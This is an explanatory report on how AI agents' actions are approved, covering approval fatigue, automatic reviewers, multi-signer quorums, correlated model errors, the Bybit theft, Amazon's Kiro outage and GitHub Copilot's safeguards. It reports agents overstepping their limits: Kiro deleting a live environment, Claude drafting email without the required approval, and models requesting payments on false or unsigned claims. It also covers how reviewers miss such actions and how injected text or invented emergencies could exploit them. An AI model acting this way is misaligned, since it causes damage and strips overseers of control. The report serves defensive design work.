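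Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because they have to approve so much. However, the testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. Anthropic was also testing the case for its own alternative to prompts.

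Some people tire of permission prompts and turn them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had allowed actions to go ahead without prompts. In 31, the prompt did not make the consequences clear, for instance when it asked the user to approve a short command that ran a whole script. The reports cover only cases where files were damaged, so they cannot show how often auto-approval goes wrong, but they show that an uninformative prompt can protect users no better than having no prompt.

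*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that a developer's repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A system that loosens its rules after many approvals may therefore be doing so when trust has not increased.

People outside the software industry did somewhat better in a simulation reported in a single-author preprint, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). Yan had 113 of them supervise an agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the actions that a model escalated. A third first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

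| Group | Prompts per person | Out-of-task actions approved when shown | Out-of-task actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Model escalated some actions | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Wrote standing rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

The standing rules had little effect because people set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision to them each time. The 67% approval rate is not directly comparable with the other two, since anyone who chose "never" for a category did not see its prompts. Yan also recruited some of this group later than the others. But the third group also blocked less overall.

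Some approvals were reasonable. In the first group, 88% agreed to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but might well be welcome. The group approved 32% of the other actions, which included reading private messages and posting publicly that the user was travelling. Yan's prompts described each action truthfully, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Effect binding would have ensured that the agent did exactly what the prompt described, so it would not have stopped the approved actions.

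One response is to ask fewer and better questions. Wang, Li and Tian describe products that request approval once per plan, or only when an agent tries to leave its sandbox, and others that let the user edit an action before approving it. Kodathala and colleagues simulated a related idea. Under their central assumptions about fatigue, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the system asked about everything and in 31% when it asked only about amounts and new payees. Of those 31 percentage points, 25 came from actions that no longer triggered a prompt, so reducing prompts helps only if the remaining ones cover the actions that matter.

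### What users can set for themselves

Users could also avoid prompts by setting clear rules in advance. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposals that let individual users have their own permission policies. They looked for three qualities: little work for the user, formally defined rules, and predictable enforcement by ordinary code that does not depend on a model's judgement. Twelve proposals reduced the user's work, eleven had formal rules and twelve had predictable enforcement, but none had all three.

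A rule precise enough for a program to enforce is usually tedious to write. Having a model write the rule from a plain sentence saves the user work, but the rule may not be what the user meant. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

Michael and Roesner also tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. These mostly offered frequent prompts or an automatic reviewer, with little in between. When they set email drafts to "Needs approval" in the Claude chatbot, Claude sometimes created one without asking. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a visible automatic review setting, off by default, but it applied to every tool in the session. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings that they could find.

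All five products are closed, so Michael and Roesner had to infer the rules from the outside, and the companies may have changed them since. Michael and Roesner's complaint about the hidden reviewer still holds, because a user who has asked to approve each action ought to know when a model is approving some of them.

### The case for and against automatic reviewers

In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, the automatic reviewer for Claude Code, blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would have blocked 943, so the human check would have added almost nothing in this setting.

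Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which the agent could read files and edit code within the project without review. For most other actions, a model first gave a quick yes-or-no answer, and a second, slower step examined anything it flagged. The reviewer saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary or the tool results. This kept the agent from persuading the reviewer to approve an action. Anthropic found that adding the commentary and tool results made the reviewer worse at catching overreach. Kodathala and colleagues found no such harm from adding the agent's explanation alone, but their models judged one action on a clearly laid out screen instead of a long transcript.

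The reviewer wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff. It missed about nine of 52 real cases (17%) in which the agent had gone too far, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Without its slower second step, the reviewer would have missed fewer of these cases (6.6%) but wrongly blocked more ordinary calls (8.5%).

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but took something the user had said as consent. A request to "clean up" a piece of work, for example, does not clearly authorise overwriting its history. A model can therefore misjudge what an approval covers, as a tired person can, and in this case there is no signature over an exact call to resolve the question.

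This probably explains why results vary so much. Anthropic's testers saw obviously dangerous commands. An outside test used 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, and auto mode missed 81% of the risky actions, according to a second-hand report in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* That test predates the version Anthropic made the default in August 2026, and ambiguous cases are rarer in ordinary work than in that test. Still, the result is a good reason not to apply the 89% figure to requests where the only doubt is what the user wanted.

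Anthropic offers two further pieces of evidence, both weaker than they look. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and a model graded the harm. In a commissioned test of prompt injection, none of the 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on the same models without auto mode had an average success rate of only 0.09%, so the reviewer had little left to catch. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of what a reviewer can add, because the attack success rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with automatic review.

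OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a version in which the agent keeps the same sandbox, with the same network and file limits, and a separate reviewer agent decides on requests to go beyond them. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval, and that the reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it reviews, compared with the 97% for people using Claude Code. A high approval rate can come from careless review or from an agent that mostly makes sensible requests, and only tests with known bad requests can distinguish the two.

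After a refusal, an agent usually looks for another way to finish the task. This is often what the user wants, but if the objection was to the aim rather than the particular command, the new route may be no better than the first. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, and OpenAI stops an agent after repeated refusals.

For the dozens of routine requests in a coding session, the evidence favours an automatic reviewer over a person who has stopped reading. The evidence is much weaker for a rare action with serious consequences, which a person would examine properly. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Microsoft's toolkit includes this distinction in its approval rules, which let a model give advice but don't count its answer as the approval where the policy requires a human.

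## Approval by several authorities, tested with language models

A company can require several reviewers to approve a request before an agent acts on it, in case one misses a bad request. SPKI's threshold subjects were one way to write such a rule. The protection depends on which groups of approvers can satisfy the rule and whether the approvers tend to make the same mistakes.

### Coalitions that can authorise or block

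An all-of rule requires every named authority to agree, and an any-of rule requires only one. A *k*-of-*n* rule covers both of these (*n*-of-*n* and 1-of-*n*) and everything in between. Any such rule amounts to a list of coalitions, meaning groups whose joint agreement is enough. For the managers Asha, Ben and Carla, the lists are:

| Rule | Smallest coalitions that can authorise | Approvals needed | Refusals that block |
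|---|---|---|---|
| Any-of | Asha; Ben; Carla | 1 | 3 |
| 2-of-3 | Asha and Ben; Asha and Carla; Ben and Carla | 2 | 2 |
| All-of | Asha, Ben and Carla | 3 | 1 |

When *k* of *n* authorities must approve an action, *n* − *k* + 1 refusals block it. Raising *k* makes it harder to push a fraudulent payment through, but easier for one absent or obstructive manager to stop a legitimate payment.

Some useful lists of approving coalitions don't correspond to any threshold. A rule in *Quantifying Trust* (2026) requires signatures from the user's assistant agent and either the human user or an underwriter who insures the job. The agent and the underwriter can therefore go ahead without the human, but the human and the underwriter can't go ahead without the agent.

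A list of coalitions also doesn't let anyone veto an action once a coalition has agreed to it, which was Ben's problem under KeyNote. *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure* (2026) solves this by counting refusals too. Its rule rejects an action if anyone with a veto refuses or if refusals reach a set number. Otherwise, it approves the action if there are enough approvals and escalates it if there are not.

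### Messages, signatures and tool access

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested rules of this kind on language models. They start from a $100 expense claim that nobody has actually approved. An agent receives a message saying that the claim is approved, and it has access to a tool that pays. Three separate relations determine whether the money moves:

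- The communication relation records which agents can send messages to which others.
- The authorisation relation lists the coalitions whose signatures can approve each action.
- The execution relation records which agents can request each action, and whether a tool gateway checks the request first.

An agent may be able to forward an approval message without having the right to sign it, or call the payment tool without having the right to approve payments. A system that treats a message from a trusted colleague as an approval does not distinguish between passing on a message and having the right to approve.

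The approval comes with a proof, which is a set of signed statements. The gateway accepts a proof for action *x* only if it passes this check:

```
accept(proof, x) =
      the signatures cover this claim, object, version, scope and action
  AND the proof is within its time limit
  AND the distinct signers include every member of some coalition in Q(x)
```

*Q(x)* is the list of coalitions for the action. Two signatures from Asha count as one. The first line is effect binding.

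The check can't establish whether the claim is true. If two managers sign a statement that the expense is valid, the gateway can confirm their signatures, but it has no independent information about the expense. Similarly, the time limit ensures that a signature is recent, but the facts may have changed since then.

Zhu and colleagues therefore define the authority cut, the size of the smallest coalition that could produce a valid proof of a false claim:

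```
cut(x) = the smallest |Q| among the coalitions Q in Q(x)
```

The cut is the smallest number of signers that must be compromised to obtain an approval, not the probability that this happens. It is one for a single signer and two for a 2-of-3 rule. These values assume that each signer controls a separate credential that nobody can forge or share, and that honest signers do not sign false claims. If one assistant holds the passwords for all three managers, compromising that assistant is enough, so the cut is one.

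### Requests made without a valid proof

Each task in Zhu and colleagues' tests had two versions, one where the claim was true and one where it was false. The acting model saw the same text in both, so it could not tell them apart. It could request the protected action, take a safer step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing.

One experiment used 48 tasks and gave each model 240 trials with a false claim and an invalid proof:

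| Model | Requested the protected action | Gateway carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column are expected because the gateway's code rejects every invalid proof, but they confirm that every request went through the gateway. The middle column contains the empirical finding. Without a gateway, a company running Nemotron or Llama would have made the payment in more than half of these trials, while one running Claude would have seen no failures and might have concluded that it did not need a gateway.

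The percentages correspond to 257 refused requests. After each refusal, Zhu and colleagues showed the model an up-to-date official record and let it choose again. It took a safe step all 257 times. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how a model behaves after a refusal that comes with no new information, because the record contained the fact the model had lacked.

Zhu and colleagues tested ten kinds of defect in the proofs themselves, including wrong scope and reused signatures, and the models detected few of them. Only a replayed, out-of-date proof greatly reduced requests in at least three models. Requests fell by 73.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 40.0 for Claude, 33.3 for Nemotron and 3.3 for Llama. A model can't verify a signature from a written description, though it can read a date in the text.

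The route a message took between agents mattered less when the message stayed the same. Zhu and colleagues counted an effect as large if it was a difference of at least ten percentage points and unlikely to be chance. None of 27 comparisons showed a large effect when identical final messages were sent along different routes. Ten of 27 did when agents along the route could rewrite the message, but no effect recurred in three models. A chain of agents can therefore change the outcome by changing the wording, though these tests don't identify a generally safer route.

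### Valid signatures on false claims

Another experiment varied the approval rule and the number of compromised signers. The table gives the share of false claims on which each model requested the protected action. Bold figures mark cases where the compromised signers could produce a valid proof.

| Model | Rule | None compromised | One compromised | Two compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Single signer | 0% | **40.0%** | **40.0%** |
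| Claude | Two required signers | 0% | 0% | **33.3%** |
| Claude | 2-of-3 | 0% | 0% | **3.3%** |
| Nemotron | Single signer | 50.0% | **66.7%** | **73.3%** |
| Nemotron | Two required signers | 50.0% | 63.3% | **70.0%** |
| Nemotron | 2-of-3 | 40.0% | 46.7% | **73.3%** |

Claude requested the action only when the signers could produce a valid proof. Nemotron often requested it even when they could not, so only the gateway gave protection in its runs. At or above the cut, the gateway gives no protection either, because the proof is valid.

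Under the 2-of-3 rule, Claude was almost as unwilling to act on true claims as on false ones, so the 3.3% is less of a success than it looks. Claude used only 0.8% of the true approvals, although the gateway would have accepted those payments. It may have treated the absence of a third signature as a missing approval, but this is a guess. A developer can avoid the problem by having ordinary code count the signatures, check whether they satisfy the rule, and pass the result to the model.

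In a later experiment with 80 tasks and 960 calls, Llama's false payments went from 0% below the cut to 100% at the cut, and it completed every legitimate payment. Llama was the only model tested. Claude and Nemotron had produced correctly formatted answers in the pilot, but Zhu and colleagues excluded them for failing behavioural checks, which may have removed more cautious models. Llama's 0% below the cut does not mean that it refuses in general, because in other experiments it requested the action in 54.2% of trials with invalid proofs and on 98.3% of false claims with no signature.

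Signatures can also make a model more likely to act without making it better at telling true claims from false ones. In an earlier experiment with 24 tasks, a signed delegation of authority raised requests on false claims by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude and Nemotron, and requests on true claims by similar amounts. All these tasks were synthetic, and an attempt to test the three relations together failed its quality checks. The results are good evidence that the relations need separate checks, but they don't show how often a company's own agents would make mistakes.

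### The arithmetic of a quorum

The authority cut counts attackers. Honest approvers also make mistakes, and these require probabilities. Suppose each of three approvers wrongly approves 10% of bad requests, independently of the others. A 2-of-3 rule fails if exactly two make the mistake or all three do:

```
exactly two:  3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9  =  0.027
all three:    0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1      =  0.001
                            total  =  0.028, or 2.8%
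```

Now suppose half of each approver's 10% comes from a cause that misleads all three at once, such as a forged invoice that they all read. This cause is present for 5% of bad requests, and the rule always fails there. For the other 95%, each approver must have an error rate of 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.26%, for the overall rate to stay at 10%. Two or more of them then err together about 0.80% of the time:

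```
0.05  +  0.95 × 0.0080  =  0.0576, or about 5.8%
```

The rule fails twice as often, even though no approver has become less accurate. The same calculation works for good requests. Suppose each approver wrongly refuses 10% of them, again with or without a shared cause for half of the errors. A 2-of-3 rule blocks a good request when at least two approvers refuse, and a 3-of-3 rule blocks it when any approver refuses.

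| Rule | Bad requests approved: independent errors | Bad requests approved: half shared | Good requests blocked: independent errors | Good requests blocked: half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One approver | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Any of three | 27.1% | 19.2% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| 2-of-3 | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% | 19.2% |

Requiring all three approvals is a hundred times safer than relying on one approver if their errors are independent, but only twice as safe if half the errors are shared. In that case, adding more approvers can't bring the failure rate below 5%, because the cause of the shared errors misleads them too.

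Shared errors also affect which approval rule is worth choosing. If a company had 1,000 good payments and ten bad ones a month, and half of the errors were shared, moving from 2-of-3 to 3-of-3 approval would block about 135 more good payments every month and stop one more bad payment roughly every 13 months. Unless the bad payments were very large, the company would do better to look for the cause of the shared errors.

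### Three signatures from one altered page

The theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit on 21 February 2025 had a shared cause of this kind. Bybit kept funds in a wallet that required at least three people to sign each transaction. According to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, attackers compromised a developer's computer at Safe{Wallet}, which provided the web page that Bybit's signers used, and altered the page's code. The altered page behaved normally for everyone else. When Bybit's signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, it did the following:

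1. It saved a copy of the real transfer.
2. It replaced the transfer with a different operation and sent that to the signer's wallet device for signing.
3. It put the details of the real transfer back beside the new signature, so that the signers would continue to see the transfer they expected.

The new operation was a "delegatecall", which runs another program's code with the wallet's powers. The attackers' program had a function named "transfer", but it replaced the code that controlled the wallet. The wallet's program checked the signatures, which were valid for this operation. The attackers then took more than $1.4 billion.

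They didn't need to steal any signer's key. In Zhu and colleagues' terms, the authority cut was at least three, but the assumption that honest signers don't sign false claims had failed for all the signers at once. A fourth signer relying on the same page would probably have signed too.

The signers had one other source of information, because some wallet devices can show a transaction's fields on their own screens. The clearest warning would have been an operation type of 1 instead of 0. But the rest was a long string of code, and Bybit had approved a similar, legitimate delegatecall that January. Rivas and colleagues, who had to reconstruct what the signers probably saw, conclude that the signers trusted the web page and didn't check the details carefully.

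*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) reports that attackers stole $100 million from Harmony Bridge in June 2022 after obtaining the private keys of two of its five signers. Requiring a third signature would have forced them to compromise another key. At Bybit, by contrast, the better remedy was a different way of checking the transaction. The same study notes that auditors had examined Bybit's wallet program but not the page where people approved transactions.

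*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes independent signers that each work out the effects of the exact data they are about to sign, without relying on a display. An operation that replaces the wallet's program would need a separate approval process. Rivas and colleagues suggest a simpler wallet program that can only make ordinary transfers, and an internal service that checks transactions against fixed rules. A rule against all delegatecalls would have blocked this theft, but also the legitimate delegatecall in January.

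The trusted approval screens that Kodathala and colleagues tested would help against an agent that lies about its request. But if three approvers use screens generated by the same gateway, an attacker who controls it can mislead all three.

### Errors that language models share

Measurements so far suggest that language models replacing the three managers would make many of the same mistakes, even if the models came from different developers.

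Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge the relation between two sentences, for example whether one follows from the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

```
effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

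nine models:   9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)  =  2.18
three models:  3 / (1 + 2 × 0.391)  =  1.68
```

At this correlation, the formula never exceeds about 2.6, no matter how many models are added to the panel. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority scored 72.0%, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

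Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern among more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. This figure doesn't carry over directly to approvals, because two reviewers who both wrongly approve a request have necessarily given the same answer. More relevant to approvals, the more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so the three best models may tend to make the same mistakes.

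*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

None of these studies tested models on approving an agent's actions. The correlations may be lower for simple checks, such as comparing an account number with a list. But they could be higher under attack, because an attacker can test messages in advance and choose one that fools several models.

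### Separate evidence

Using different models also can't help much if they all read the same false record. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to delete a copy of a database. A monitoring service reports that nobody is using the copy, although three queries are running. Three reviewers who all rely on this service may approve the deletion. If one of them reads the network traffic instead and another reads the database's own status, those two can see the activity and outvote the third.

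He and Yu count the smallest number of faulty sources that could reach enough reviewers to authorise an action. If all the reviewers depend on one source, this number is one, however many reviewers there are. Adding reviewers without raising the number of approvals required can't increase this number, and it can make bad approvals more likely. If each reviewer independently approves 10% of bad requests, a 2-of-3 rule approves 2.8% of them, but a 2-of-5 rule approves 8.1%, because there are more pairs of reviewers who could both be wrong.

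In a simulation, He and Yu made one source faulty and measured how often the reviewers approved an unsafe action:

| Three reviewers | 2-of-3 | 3-of-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same evidence | 97.3% | 74.4% |
| Different models, same evidence | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate evidence | 6.7% | 0.1% |

In He and Yu's simulation, separate evidence made a large difference, while different models made almost none. However, they used no real models. They set the error probabilities themselves and left faults in a shared model out of this comparison, so it couldn't have shown a benefit from using different models. The simulation illustrates their theory but doesn't measure how real reviewers behave. He and Yu have published 120 tasks for testing real models but no results from them.

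Separate evidence matters for human approvers too. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) describes a design in which *k* of *n* named people must sign before a halted agent can resume. The design counts each person only once, and when two signers were required, none of 2,000 attempts with one stolen key succeeded. But every signer signs the same evidence, which the halted system has prepared. If that evidence is wrong, two honest people can approve the same mistake. Fernandez acknowledges that a valid signature doesn't make a decision sound. The signatures establish who was responsible, and a company that also wants a better decision has to give at least one signer another source of information.

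### All-of by default, and emergencies

Someone also has to choose the rule for each kind of action, and may forget. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a design for enforcing rules while agents run, makes all-of the default. An action needs the authority of every relevant principal unless the policy explicitly sets an any-of rule, which makes one principal enough and must define who qualifies. Besanson's reason is that a silent any-of default would let an agent act when some of the necessary authorities had never agreed.

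All-of is a safe default when the setting is missing, but it best suits approvers who judge different questions. In Besanson's procurement example, the requester authorises the purchase, a manager approves it and the finance department releases the budget. A 2-of-3 rule would let the requester and the manager spend money that finance had not released. A quorum makes more sense when the approvers judge the same question and one can stand in for another. If three managers all check whether a supplier is genuine, requiring all three to approve will block many good payments, as the arithmetic above shows.

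An all-of rule also fails when any one approver is unreachable. If each of three approvers is independently unreachable 5% of the time, an all-of rule can't get its approvals 14.3% of the time, compared with 0.7% for a 2-of-3 rule. Neither rule works when all three are asleep, as they may be at night.

Besanson allows for emergencies through any-of rules, for example by letting any senior clinician authorise an exception. SARC takes the intersection of what the principals permit and what each agent in the chain may do, so a clinician's approval can't authorise an agent to act outside its remit. If the intersection is empty, the workflow stops. Besanson evaluated SARC on a simulated procurement task, comparing ways of enforcing rules, so the results provide little evidence on how well all-of defaults or emergency exceptions work in practice.

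An exception reduces the authority cut for every action it covers. If a payment normally needs three approvals but only one in an emergency, an attacker will try to fake an emergency. The cut is then one, unless declaring an emergency requires another authority. An agent that can declare the emergency itself is especially dangerous, because an attacker could use injected text to make it do so. He and Yu's benchmark includes such a case, an access request whose summary cites an invented emergency. A reviewer could discover that the incident didn't exist by looking it up in the separate incident system.

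A company can limit the damage by allowing exceptions only for actions that can't wait, and by giving each exception a short expiry and a low cap. The emergency power to isolate a failing server needn't include the power to delete it. Where an action can be undone, one person could authorise it immediately and the others could review it while there is still time to reverse it. For actions that go ahead without insurance, *Quantifying Trust* instead requires the human user to acknowledge explicitly that they accept the full risk. This doesn't make the action safer, but it ensures that the person who will bear the loss has agreed to the risk.

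## The Kiro outage and the second reviewer for coding agents

Coding agents write and change software, and some can also change a company's live systems. The usual protection against a bad change is approval by a second person. Banks call this maker-checker. One employee, the maker, enters a transaction, and another, the checker, has to approve it before it takes effect. In software, the checker is a colleague who reads a change before it goes live. With an agent, it is less obvious who the maker is. If only the agent counts as the maker, the person who gave it the task can act as the checker and so put a change through alone.

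### Thirteen hours in December

Kiro is a coding agent that Amazon introduced in July 2025. In mid-December, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let it change a live system. The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" and that a 13-hour interruption followed. GeekWire, which compared the newspaper's account with Amazon's reply, identifies the system as Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in an AWS region in mainland China.

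According to The Decoder, a senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention. The exact instruction isn't public. AWS wrote an internal report on the cause but never released it, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

Gizmodo reports that two people normally have to approve Kiro's changes, but that this time the agent was working with an engineer who had broader permissions. The AI Incident Database's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent’s mistake* (2026), a copy of The Verge's report, adds that Kiro had the same permissions as its operator. AWS probably enforced the two approvals only on the usual route for changes, and the engineer's role would have let the agent bypass it.

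### Amazon's reply

Amazon published a rebuttal the same week. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and wrote that the same could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. It called the event extremely limited because it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. An AWS spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before every action by default, and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

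Amazon also denied that AWS had had a second such outage. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, reports that three employees said Q Developer, an Amazon chatbot for programmers, had been involved in an earlier one. The spokesperson told GeekWire that this incident happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon and the newspaper disagree less on the central point than the headlines suggested. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon's statement neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, and the newspaper's original story already included Amazon's defence that this was user error.

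Both accounts can be true, because the engineer's role permitted the deletion and the agent decided to carry it out. As Amazon rightly says, a person with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand. But that person would have had to decide to delete it, whereas Kiro's operator may only have decided to let the agent fix a problem. A slightly too broad role is more dangerous when an agent has it, because the agent may use permissions its operator had forgotten.

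Kiro's default request for authorisation wouldn't have replaced the missing second person's approval, because it goes to whoever is running the agent, and an engineer who answers it is still acting alone. A narrower role would have prevented the deletion, and so would a separate credential that let Kiro update but not delete. AWS could also have attached the approval rule to the environment itself, so that nobody, whatever their role, could delete it without a second person's agreement.

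### Peer review and the March outages

Amazon's main published remedy was joint approval, in the form of "mandatory peer review for production access", meaning access to the live systems that customers use. Jacobs also reports extra staff training in using AI tools. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer. It is also unclear from the wording what the peer reviews. If a colleague approves an engineer's access for the afternoon, an agent with the engineer's permissions can still delete something an hour later without anyone else seeing the request. Reviewing the deletion itself would give better protection.

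Amazon's shopping site then had four serious incidents in one week of March 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that one of them kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. The Financial Times reported that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone deleted the reference before the meeting for which the document was written. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon added that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected.

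NDTV, relaying a Business Insider report on internal documents, reported 120,000 lost orders from an outage on 2 March and 6.3 million from another on 5 March. According to the documents, the second outage was caused by a production change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process. If so, a change had again reached a live system without going through Amazon's existing approval process, and adding another approver to that process would not have helped.

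The same documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, during which two people had to review each change. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports another rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's agreement for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that no such requirement existed, and in its published reply it denied introducing any new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools.

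That denial does not necessarily contradict the two-reviewer rule, which could apply to every change on the critical systems, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Such a rule would be easier to enforce than one limited to AI-written code. The narrower rule would also have missed the incident with the outdated wiki, because there a person acted on an AI tool's advice.

### Multi-party approval as a cloud service

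AWS also offers customers a service called Multi-party approval, which holds certain sensitive operations until a quorum of approvers agrees. An administrator names the team of approvers and sets how many must agree. Even an administrator with broad permissions can't complete such an operation alone. A typical use is access to a protected backup vault, which a company may need after an attacker has taken over its main account.

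The approvers are users in the company's staff directory who respond through a web portal, so the service has no separate role for an agent as an approver. But an agent with access to an employee's account and authentication could presumably approve a request as that employee. A company that wants human approval has to keep those credentials away from its agents. The service also covers only a limited set of operations, so it does not provide general protection against deletions like Kiro's.

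### A Copilot change from request to merge

GitHub, a website where developers store and review code, has a coding agent called Copilot cloud agent (formerly Copilot coding agent). Unlike Kiro in December, it works under tighter limits than its user does.

Developers on GitHub usually work on a branch, a separate line of changes to a project's code. A pull request proposes merging the branch into the main version. GitHub can also run workflows, which are automated jobs such as testing the code or publishing a release.

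Suppose Mina, a developer at the company with the purchasing agent, finds that its payment tool accepts £5,000.99 despite a £5,000 cap. She assigns the bug to Copilot. Under the rules that GitHub sets out, the fix then goes through these steps:

1. Copilot starts work because Mina has permission to write to the repository, the project's store of code. GitHub doesn't show the agent comments from people without that permission. It also removes hidden text, which an attacker could use for prompt injection.
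2. GitHub creates a new branch for the fix, and Copilot can push changes only to that branch. If Mina had instead mentioned Copilot on an existing pull request, it could have written to that pull request's branch.
3. A firewall restricts which websites Copilot can reach. By default, GitHub allows its own services and a recommended list of sites from which the agent can download other software the project needs. If the firewall blocks a request, the pull request carries a warning.
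4. Copilot scans its code for security flaws, leaked passwords and unsafe dependencies, gets a second opinion from GitHub's automatic reviewer, and tries to fix what they find.
5. Copilot proposes the fix in a draft pull request. Workflows don't run on it until a person with write permission clicks "Approve and run workflows".
6. Mina reads the fix, but her approval doesn't count towards the number the repository requires. Her colleague Tom has to approve it.
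7. A person marks the pull request as ready and merges it. Copilot can do neither.

The main rules combine several kinds of protection:

| Rule | Kind | Exception or setting |
|---|---|---|
| Only people with write permission can give Copilot a task | Ordinary access check | Automations can accept events from others if the customer opts in |
| Copilot can push to one branch and can't approve or merge | Carried constraint | On an existing pull request, Copilot uses that branch |
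| The firewall limits network access | Host limit | The customer can change or disable it |
| A person releases the workflows | Approval by one person | An administrator can switch it off |
| Someone other than the requester approves the change | Joint approval | Applies only if the repository requires approvals |

The branch rule is a carried constraint because it is part of the agent's own credential. Even if Mina is allowed to change the main branch, Copilot doesn't gain that permission by working for her. The repository's existing branch protections also apply to the agent. These are host limits because GitHub enforces them on whoever pushes code.

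Excluding Mina's approval treats her as the maker, even though Copilot wrote every line. Without this exclusion, she could avoid her company's review rule by having the agent write what she wanted and approving it herself. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* makes clear that the exclusion matters only where the repository requires approvals. In other repositories, a human still has to review and merge the change, but Mina could do both herself.

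A company can set up an automation that starts Copilot without anyone assigning the task, either on a schedule or in response to an event such as a new bug report. GitHub attributes the resulting pull request to whoever created the automation, and that person can't approve it. This rule preserves a second human reviewer, though the creator may not have known about the particular task.

### Releasing a workflow before review

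Workflows need their own rule because running code can do damage before anyone merges it. A workflow may have access to passwords or permission to change the repository. If Copilot's branch contained a harmful test script, running the tests could expose those passwords even if Tom later rejected the pull request. GitHub therefore advises reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully.

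Mina can release the workflows herself, since the rule requires one person with write permission and doesn't exclude the requester. The rule protects against a misbehaving agent if she reads the change first, but it doesn't protect against Mina. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that GitHub had treated Copilot like an outside contributor to an open-source project. In March 2026, GitHub gave administrators a setting to run the workflows automatically, because waiting for approval delays the test results.

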